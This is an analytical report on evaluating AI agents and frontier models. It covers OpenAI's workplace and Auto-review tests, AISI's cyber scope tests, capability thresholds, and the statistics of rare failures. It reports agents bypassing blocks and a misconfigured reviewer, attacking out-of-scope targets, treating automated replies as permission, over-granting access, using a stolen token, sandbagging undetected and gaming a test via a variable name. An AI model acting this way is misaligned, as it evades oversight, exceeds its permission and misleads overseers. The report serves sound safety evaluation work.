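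The policy also narrows the gap between the two models. Astra had 82% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol without the policy, and just over 60% fewer with it. The smaller figure is more relevant to customers because they get the policy by default.

OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the 4.5% figure does not estimate how often Astra leaks data in an ordinary office. The published table also omits how many tasks the agent finished and how often it asked needless questions. An agent that asked for approval before every step could score 0% throughout, but its owner would probably start approving requests without reading them. The policy consists of instructions, so it protects the owner only when the model notices that an instruction applies.

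OpenAI advertised a bigger improvement at Astra's launch. On an internal benchmark of hard business tasks, where a model might share a dashboard too broadly or delete data, OpenAI found that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures imply that Fable 5.1's rate was less than half of Sol's (0.110 / 0.253 is about 0.43), so Fable 5.1 had already achieved much of Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI also ran this benchmark while it was training Astra. If the results influenced the training, Astra had an advantage over Fable 5.1 that it wouldn't have in a test written afterwards.

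OpenAI gave dots a harder version of the workplace tests, made up of the cases most likely to go wrong. The rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.84%. This rate isn't comparable with Astra's 3.0% in the table, because it comes from harder tasks and counts only severe misbehaviour.

### Refusals and warnings

Two OpenAI tests start when an agent learns, halfway through a task, that it may not do something. One of them uses Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex. Auto-review has just blocked the agent's command and told the agent not to try anything substantively similar. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job. It fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a badly configured Auto-review to get past the block.

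Sol failed in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never failed. Nearly all of Sol's failures were retries, but it exploited the bad configuration in 0.3% of runs.

In the other test, the barrier is part of the working environment, such as an access-denied error or a content policy notice. Sol noticed the barrier and looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

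The wording of the barrier may explain much of the difference between Sol's 5% and its 64%. Auto-review's message forbids similar attempts, while an error message may only report that one method failed. Programmers routinely work around errors, often rightly. If the assistant finds the payroll folder locked, the owner may have forgotten to share it, or she may not want the assistant to open it. OpenAI fails an agent that breaks the spirit of the restriction, so bypassing the lock counts as a failure even if the owner wouldn't have minded.

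The 19% figure is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and OpenAI notes that the test mostly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out safeguards that might have stopped the agent. But the agent can't always tell whether the stakes are low, and a habit of trying to get around locks, though harmless in most folders, would be serious in a few.

OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have practised on them. OpenAI doesn't say this about the workplace tests, and it trained Astra to follow the confirmation policy they use. The results on refusals and warnings are therefore better evidence than the workplace results that Astra's caution extends to new cases. They don't prove that it extends to every kind of case, because OpenAI penalised unauthorised actions on many other tasks during training, and some of those tasks may have been quite similar to the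 tests.

In the hidden-prize test, a model gets a hacking problem and should know, without being told, to leave the surrounding software alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's general penalties for cheating during training may have contributed to Astra's result.

Sol's figure varies between OpenAI publications. OpenAI's launch announcement gave 48% for what appears to be the same test. In an updated version, Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. Astra's figure was zero each time.

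### Access that a task no longer needs, or never did

An agent can exceed its permissions by using access that the user has withdrawn. When OpenAI changed the terms of a job partway through, dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission changed explicitly. The four failures were among the other 32 episodes (12.5%), and OpenAI says the boundaries in those four were somewhat ambiguous.

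Ambiguity was also the problem in the chained tasks, where dots had to infer their permissions. Most users probably expect their assistant to know that permission to open the payroll folder for one job doesn't cover the next, and few would think to say so.

Misleading notifications did not cause dots to misbehave in any of 151 tasks. When n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, so a rate of up to 2% on tasks like these is still consistent with this result.

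Auto-review should catch some of the agent's mistakes. OpenAI tested it on 30 edited records in each of six categories. One category covered misused credentials, expanded access and weakened protections, and another covered cases where it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Auto-review generally did well, but slightly less well when authorisation was unclear. Dots also made their mistakes in unclear cases, so the reviewer is somewhat weaker where it is most needed. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests from its own staff to check how often Auto-review blocked normal work.

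These tests provide little information about how much access an agent asks for or gives to other agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists "excessive access" among the behaviours that Astra is less prone to, but its workplace table has no row with that name. The closest row is "security weakening", where Astra scored 0.0%.

Yet when OpenAI replayed tasks from its own staff, it found Astra granting too much access. In one task, an employee had asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the results. Astra allowed the helper to take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each one. In another, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. Cases this serious occurred in well under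 one task in a thousand. Astra got fewer flags than Sol overall, but it searched for credentials more often.

A direct test of excessive permissions would be easy to build. A tester could ask the mail assistant to set up a weekly summary of new messages and offer it three connectors: one that only reads, one that also sends, and one with full control of the account. The task needs only read access. The tester would measure the share of runs in which the assistant chose a broader connector, without having to wait for the extra access to cause damage.

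### Anthropic's tests of over-eager behaviour

Anthropic tests for over-eager and destructive behaviour as part of a larger automated audit, which puts each model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best audit scores of any so far, and that it was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to act outside the boundaries it had been given.

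Reversibility is worth measuring. If an assistant files an email in the wrong folder, the owner can move it back, but she can't recall a payroll file sent to the wrong person. OpenAI's table partly reflects this distinction by listing destructive actions separately, but it puts leaks to colleagues and strangers in the same row.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. In an impossible task, the agent has to choose between admitting failure and exceeding its permissions. Agents never face that choice in OpenAI's workplace tests, because every task has a safe solution. A model could do well on all of them and still misbehave when it can't complete a task within its permissions. OpenAI's hidden-prize test covers that situation, but only for hacking.

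Anthropic's claim compares the model with the company's own recent models. "Much less likely" could describe a fall from 20% to 5% or from 2% to 0.5%, so a customer can't use it to choose between Opus 5.5 and Astra. In *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Goel reports Anthropic's statement that its newer Fable 5.2 did as well as recent versions, or better, on most alignment measures. It may have done worse on a few, and someone about to connect her files would want to know whether deleting things was one of them.

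A model that respects its user's limits may still help a user with bad intentions. Anthropic tested misuse separately, in Claude Code and computer use, without its production safeguards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

### The UK institute's simulated cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result for Astra. It built its test after real incidents, including one in its own earlier cyber exercise, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to Sol. AISI had named the networks that the agents could attack. According to OpenAI, it had not told them how they could use the open internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing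 cause.

The new test simulated a similar situation. Astra had a difficult hacking exercise to solve, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so nothing reached a real system. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12.0%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. OpenAI published both results in its card on 3 September.

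In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time but often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked for permission (81%), but sometimes continued after receiving only automated messages (27%). The automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

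Asking for confirmation protects the user only if a person answers or the agent treats silence as a no. If the owner of a mail assistant sets up an automatic reply before a holiday, telling people to do whatever they think best, the assistant shouldn't treat that reply as permission to send the payroll.

### The institute's later figures

AISI published different numbers on 28 September. Astra completed an attack outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, Help Net Security reported. In a one-line summary of the work, AISI says such activity is more frequent with Astra than with previous OpenAI models.

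Neither OpenAI's card nor the press report explains why 12.0% became 29.2%. The later figure can't come from the same 499 runs, because no whole number of runs out of 499 rounds to 29.2%. A looser definition of failure seems unlikely to be the cause, since the September figure counts completed attacks, while the card describes a range of malicious actions. It's more likely that AISI ran a different set of scenarios, perhaps with more that tend to provoke attacks. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

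In both publications, Astra went out of scope less often when its instructions were clear. In the later tests, when AISI's instructions limited the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Together, the results suggest that Astra went out of scope in between an eighth and a third of runs when the instructions were ambiguous, and rarely when they were clear. Either figure could mislead if quoted without the instructions Astra had.

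AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, so neither figure can be used to predict how Astra would behave for customers. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about real networks. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated before they acted, so a model that will attack anything it believes to be simulated could still attack real systems by mistake.

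### Why a developer's zero and an outsider's 29% can both be correct

OpenAI found no attacks by Astra in its hidden-prize test, while AISI found many in its own test. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Sol solved the assigned problem in 0.3% of its runs in the updated hidden-prize test, so it must have had at least 286 runs. If Astra had as many, its true attack rate on that test was probably below about 1%, far lower than the 12% and 29.2% that AISI found.

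OpenAI monitored only its two planted targets, while AISI simulated an internet with outside projects and their maintainers, and counted attacks on any of them. A model that has learned not to tamper with a test's own infrastructure may still tamper with an outside project that seems to offer a way to get the answer.

The two tests rank the models differently. Sol attacked in more than half of OpenAI's runs and Astra in none, while in AISI's later results Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Ability might explain part of this, because an attack through an outside project takes many steps, and a weaker model may start an attack but fail to finish it. But AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra, so ability is probably not the whole explanation.

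A developer and an outside tester also choose their scenarios for different reasons. OpenAI needs tests it can repeat on each new model to see whether a known failure has gone away. AISI was looking for conditions under which Astra would fail, and one was a gap in the instructions. An overall rate is an average over the situations a tester chose, so two honest testers can get very different rates from the same model.

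The security company Socket draws a similar distinction in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It accepts that Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but not that Astra will reliably respect its scope everywhere. This seems right, because OpenAI's results are good evidence of improvement in the situations it tested, and AISI's result is good evidence that the improvement is missing or reversed in some others.

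OpenAI doesn't seem to consider the problem solved either, since staying within scope was one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

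## Tests of dangerous capabilities and how a threshold is declared crossed

The better an agent is at hacking, the more damage it can do if it ignores its limits, so OpenAI also had to find out how capable GPT-6 Astra was. One way for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (Hardened systems have extra defences against attack.) Nobody can test this directly, because a company can't let a model attack real power stations and the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI has to use substitute tests, and someone has to judge whether they are good enough.

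### From a threat to a score

Testers start by describing a route to harm. In biology, for example, a novice might try to make a known pathogen with a chatbot's help. Specialists then look for bottlenecks, the steps at which most attempts would fail. One bottleneck that OpenAI tests for is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and "tacit" knowledge, which scientists pick up in the lab and rarely write down.

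Testers need safe tasks that call for the same skill as the dangerous ones. For one test, OpenAI had scientists write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, introduce mistakes and describe the failed results. The model has to work out what went wrong. The procedures aren't available online, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

Testers also need a human score for comparison. Twelve other scientists with PhDs answered the same questions, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold". Because the panel is so small, two or three people's scores largely determine the threshold. The table shows Astra's results on this test and on the other three that OpenAI uses for its High level in biology.

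| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four tests with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI had no formula for turning these results into a rating. As a precaution, it decided to treat Astra as High, and added that studies in real laboratories might eventually change this conclusion.

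### Refusals, tools and effort

On the tacit knowledge test, the result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra's raw score was well below the threshold, which would suggest that it lacked the skill, but OpenAI had trained the model to decline questions like these. The raw and refusal-adjusted scores are consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. Counting the 16 as correct gives the highest score Astra could have reached. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions from its scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra exceeds the threshold by either method.

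Access has an even larger effect on the hacking results. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved defenders a version of Astra with fewer restrictions. On a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 5% to 90%. A tester with an ordinary account would have concluded that both models were poor at writing exploits and that Astra was slightly worse than Sol.

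A model can also do better with a web browser, more time or software that coordinates several copies of it. Testers call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation". How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker in the scenario. An amateur would probably use an ordinary product and a jailbreak found online, while a well-funded group might remove the model's refusals and build its own tools. A model that fails a test today might pass it with techniques discovered after release, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a margin for them or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

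These tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on some evaluations, it did so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance. This makes a low score from a model this capable less reassuring, although it isn't evidence that Astra held back in its biology or hacking tests, where nobody had told it to.

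### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Inexpensive tests are mostly useful for ruling a danger out. A model that can't explain why an experiment described in writing failed probably can't guide a novice through a real one. But a model that can explain it may still be little help to someone who doesn't know which question to ask or can't hold a pipette steady, so the developer needs a harder test after a high score.

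The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, listed here roughly from least to most expensive. In a relative assessment, which takes days, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment, like OpenAI's biology tests, takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, the developer acts out a large part of a threat scenario, for instance by giving novices a laboratory task with and without a model's help. A simulation provides the strongest evidence that a danger is real, but it is so expensive that the Forum suggests running one periodically, not for every release.

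In June 2026, Anthropic could easily judge that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for AI research. It scored below the company's more powerful Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, and Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. This reasoning is sound as long as the finding about Mythos 5 was correct.

Using a bottleneck test to rule out a danger is riskier, because the experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model could be poor at inventing new threats and still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. Attackers could also combine two models that would not be dangerous alone, using one for ideas and the other for practical details.

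When a developer announces that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it can no longer make the case that the model lacks the ability, even if tests haven't shown that the model has it. Some developers then make a precautionary designation, applying the safeguards for the higher level without proof that the model has reached it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its tests included measuring how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons and having experts try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave meaningful help, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections.

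### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI models and who had only the internet. They registered their plan in advance and fixed the statistical analysis before they learned who had been in which group, so they couldn't look at the results and then pick the most favourable comparison.

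The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that gap could have been chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from modestly lowering the success rate to more than doubling it.

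The result is a reason not to rely on written tests. Models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, yet novices with access to the models rarely completed the laboratory work. This may be partly because a benchmark gives the model a well-posed question, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and carry out the advice by hand.

The trial does not show that the models were safe, though. So few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The participants were also novices, so the trial provides no evidence about how much a model helps a trained biologist. On the other hand, it may overstate the danger, since it gave people a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

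The trial's biggest limitation is its age. The researchers tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer ones. The trial can't support a conclusion about Astra. Waiting for a trial like this before every launch would delay each model by months, but a developer that didn't wait would have to extrapolate from older models.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

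OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability in two steps. First, on 6 August 2026, it concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The tests were preliminary, and OpenAI was still measuring the model.

Immediately after the announcement, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and strengthened the protection of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required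 only for training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI therefore took on much of the burden of a Critical rating before it had decided that Astra met the criteria for one.

It made that decision on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The numerical evidence came from automated tests run by OpenAI and by Irregular, a security company:

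| Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how 262 programs function without their source code, four tries each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software of the kind OpenAI uses to contain models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

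Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web page code. OpenAI distrusted this result because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

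These scores show that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI set no score on any of these tests that would mean Critical, so the scores could not establish that Astra had reached that level. To decide that, OpenAI relied mainly on two experiments supervised by its own experts. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of a model that work on parts of the job), but were forbidden to give it ideas or steer its research.

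In the first experiment, Astra took 29 hours to break into a hardened web browser. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

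Interpreting these experiments took expert judgement. The experts had to decide whether the targets were hardened enough, and they discounted the first browser result when they found that its target wasn't. Someone then had to decide whether one browser and one operating system could represent "many" critical systems. That is a large generalisation from two examples, though both were widely used products and Astra needed no human guidance.

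Someone who had only Irregular's report might reasonably have left Astra at High. In Irregular's tests, Astra also found severe flaws, including one that let a stranger read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The two sets of results needn't conflict. Irregular used different targets and may have defined "fully hardened" more strictly. It also ran its tests without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web. OpenAI says only that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". If OpenAI had tested Astra offline, without subagents and with a one-day limit, it would have had no working browser attack to report and might have rated the same model differently.

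OpenAI's conclusion still seems reasonable. A working attack on the current release of a hardened browser is much closer to what the definition describes than any benchmark score is, and real attackers would have web access. The evidence for "many" systems is weak. But if OpenAI overrated Astra, it did so against its own interest, because the rating required stronger safeguards and contributed to a delayed and restricted release.

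### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic used comparison more when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already decided was below CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of them. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limited how far the model could replace scarce human experts, which no test score measures directly.

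An argument from comparison depends on the earlier finding being correct. Anthropic had also judged Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, to be below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. If it was wrong about the Mythos models, it could repeat the mistake for every later model that resembles them. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research since its previous one, so "not crossed" may not mean the same thing in every system card.

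The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate problems that are easy to fix from real limits on what a model can do. Only a real limit is a strong reason to put a model below a threshold. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic explained that Opus 5 was weaker in biology because it wasted effort checking its own work and made tasks more elaborate than necessary. An attacker might be able to correct these habits with better instructions.

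For AI research, Anthropic asked whether Opus 5.5 could substitute for its scientists and engineers, and whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. It answered no to both, because the model was "far from" replacing staff and the company's internal measures did not show such a doubling. External testing produced findings consistent with these answers, and Anthropic named METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators.

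Measuring a twofold speed-up requires an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI. Progress can also speed up because a company hires more people or buys more computers, so someone has to decide how much of the gain to credit to the models. A finding of "no sustained doubling" also reveals little about how close the threshold is. It would be true of a speed-up of 1.2 times or 1.9 times, and at 1.9 times a small further gain from the next model could cross the threshold.

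OpenAI relied more on scores in its equivalent decision about Astra. One of its tests consists of 41 real bugs from its own research that had each taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which was below the indicative threshold for High. A score like this is easier for an outsider to check than a judgement about replacing staff, though finding bugs is only a small part of research. Soon afterwards, in November, OpenAI rated a later model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement.

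### What remains when every model passes

thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work are "fully saturated" and that the company is "going on vibes". After the release of Opus 4.6 in February, he had already written, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic's process was breaking down, although he thought the release decision itself was correct. He also accepts the logic of comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5. His objection is that the comparison leaves nobody with a working test of whether either model is dangerous.

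The objection is strong. Once every new model passes the cheap tests, those tests can't even rule out a danger. Unless the developer runs more expensive tests, it has only expert judgement to rely on. OpenAI has a milder form of the same problem, since it thinks two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold may be saturated.

Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, the policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more emphasis on assessing overall risk. An overall assessment may describe the danger better, but it also depends more on judgement.

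Developers can reply that they don't need a precise answer if they take precautions whenever they are unsure. OpenAI, for example, doesn't know whether Astra would really help a novice make a pathogen, but it has applied the High safeguards for biology anyway. If they turn out to be unnecessary, they will mostly have inconvenienced legitimate researchers. Anthropic likewise gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had developed for Fable 5, without deciding that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2.

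This reply works best when the safeguards for the next level already exist and the developer can afford them. At the highest levels, a precautionary designation might mean stopping development or withholding a product, so a developer has a strong incentive to find that the model falls just short. OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence that a company can resist that incentive. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic called the judgement much less clear than before but still put the model below the threshold, whereas a strict precautionary rule would have put it above.

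Developers can also write harder tests. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI retired two tests and introduced three based on unpublished laboratory data. By reading transcripts from one of the retired tests, OpenAI discovered that some unfinished versions of the model had used a variable name in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. Astra scored well below the threshold on all three new tests. In one, models predict which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, and Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

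Here, too, the threshold for the measured score is a judgement. OpenAI chose 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that the figure was difficult to set. Publishing the threshold at least lets outsiders hold the company to it. If a later model scores 0.76, OpenAI will have to treat the score as a warning or explain why the threshold was wrong.

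## How high to set a pass mark

Nobody knows exactly how a score on OpenAI's virus test translates into danger, but a developer choosing a pass mark for a mail assistant can estimate how many failures it would allow. If the assistant leaks private data in one task out of 10,000, and customers give it a million tasks a month, about 100 tasks a month will end in a leak. The developer then has to decide whether 100 leaks a month are acceptable, and check whether its tests could detect a rate that low.

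### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the developer runs 500 trials and sees no leaks. If the trials are independent and the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 leaks a month. The earlier shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials, known in medicine as the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that seeing no bad events doesn't mean there is no risk.

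The developer needs about 30,000 trials without a leak to show that the rate is below 0.01%, or about 47,000 if the test allows one leak. Products that meet this limit will often fail such a test. An assistant with a true rate of 0.005%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a leak. To pass 95% of the time, an assistant would need a true rate of about 1 in 585,000.

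These figures assume independent trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that treating pages from one bank statement as separate trials can badly understate the uncertainty. Injection tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Trajectory Labs, the outside tester, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for a model could be up to 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 72 independent results, and the rate could be up to 4%.

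The same test gives little evidence of how much auto mode helped. Without auto mode, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be luck.

For dangerous capabilities, how much a clean record shows also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task where an agent has failed ten times out of ten at each step. They calculate how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. The record supports up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that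 saves its work is closer to the lower figure. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't establish.

Developers also have to worry about failures they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. The method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind not yet seen. The developer can check this limit after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit would not be valid if used this way.

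Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and found 538 kinds of failure. At most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure, yet it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. With an AI grader doing some of the checking, they needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. The method also requires the test tasks to match real use, or to differ from it in a known way. Since even a limit as loose as 10% takes this much testing, few developers could honestly claim to have seen nearly every way their agent can fail.

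### Severity and reversibility

A pass mark based only on how often an assistant fails treats a misfiled email and a leaked payroll file as equally bad. Suppose the assistant misfiles an email in one task out of 100 and leaks a payroll file in one out of 10,000. Its overall failure rate is 1.01%. If leaks doubled, the rate would rise only to 1.02%, and a reviewer might not notice.

Irreversible failures need a much stricter pass mark than reversible ones. Suppose a model misfiles 10,000 emails and causes 100 leaks in a million tasks. Refiling the emails might take a minute each, or about 167 hours in total, but nobody can undo the leaks. After release, a developer can still find the fault behind a reversible failure, fix the product and undo most of the damage, but it has to find irreversible failures beforehand.

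A developer could set a separate limit for each level of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that regulators in other industries often set one limit for accidents that kill one person and another for accidents that kill many. An AI developer could base its limits on a severity scale like the one Anthropic used to compare auto mode with users who approved each action themselves. That scale ran from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company at 10. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model assigned the scores, and these rates don't apply to ordinary sessions.

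### A fixed number

British nuclear regulation is a good example of a fixed limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, a plant is unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that risk is below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, regulators usually require the operator to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

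No one can run a nuclear plant for three million years to check the lower limit, so the industry relies on calculation. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that American nuclear regulators calculate the probability of the limited set of events that could damage the reactor core. AI could cause harm in many more ways, and there are no past AI-assisted weapons attacks from which to estimate a frequency, so any figure for such an attack would depend heavily on expert guesses.

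The best argument for a fixed number is that a company has to choose it before seeing the results. Once a model is finished and a launch date is near, the company has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A number also makes disagreements easier to settle. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. "Meaningful uplift", a common phrase in rules on biological weapons, fails this standard because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes, it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

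The main weakness of the comparison is that it depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy when the evidence is mostly opinion. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no one person can easily skew the total.

For now, they recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable risk, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It would then test for that ability, which is much easier to measure than the risk. They also want the limit to "inform", not "determine", the decision. A company that exceeded it might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

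A fixed numerical pass mark works well for email assistants, because leaks in tests are fairly easy to count. It works worst for rare catastrophes, where people most want one. The unit also matters, because a limit per task allows total harm to grow as fast as the number of tasks. AI developers usually report failures per attempt or per task, whereas the nuclear limits apply to a plant for a year.

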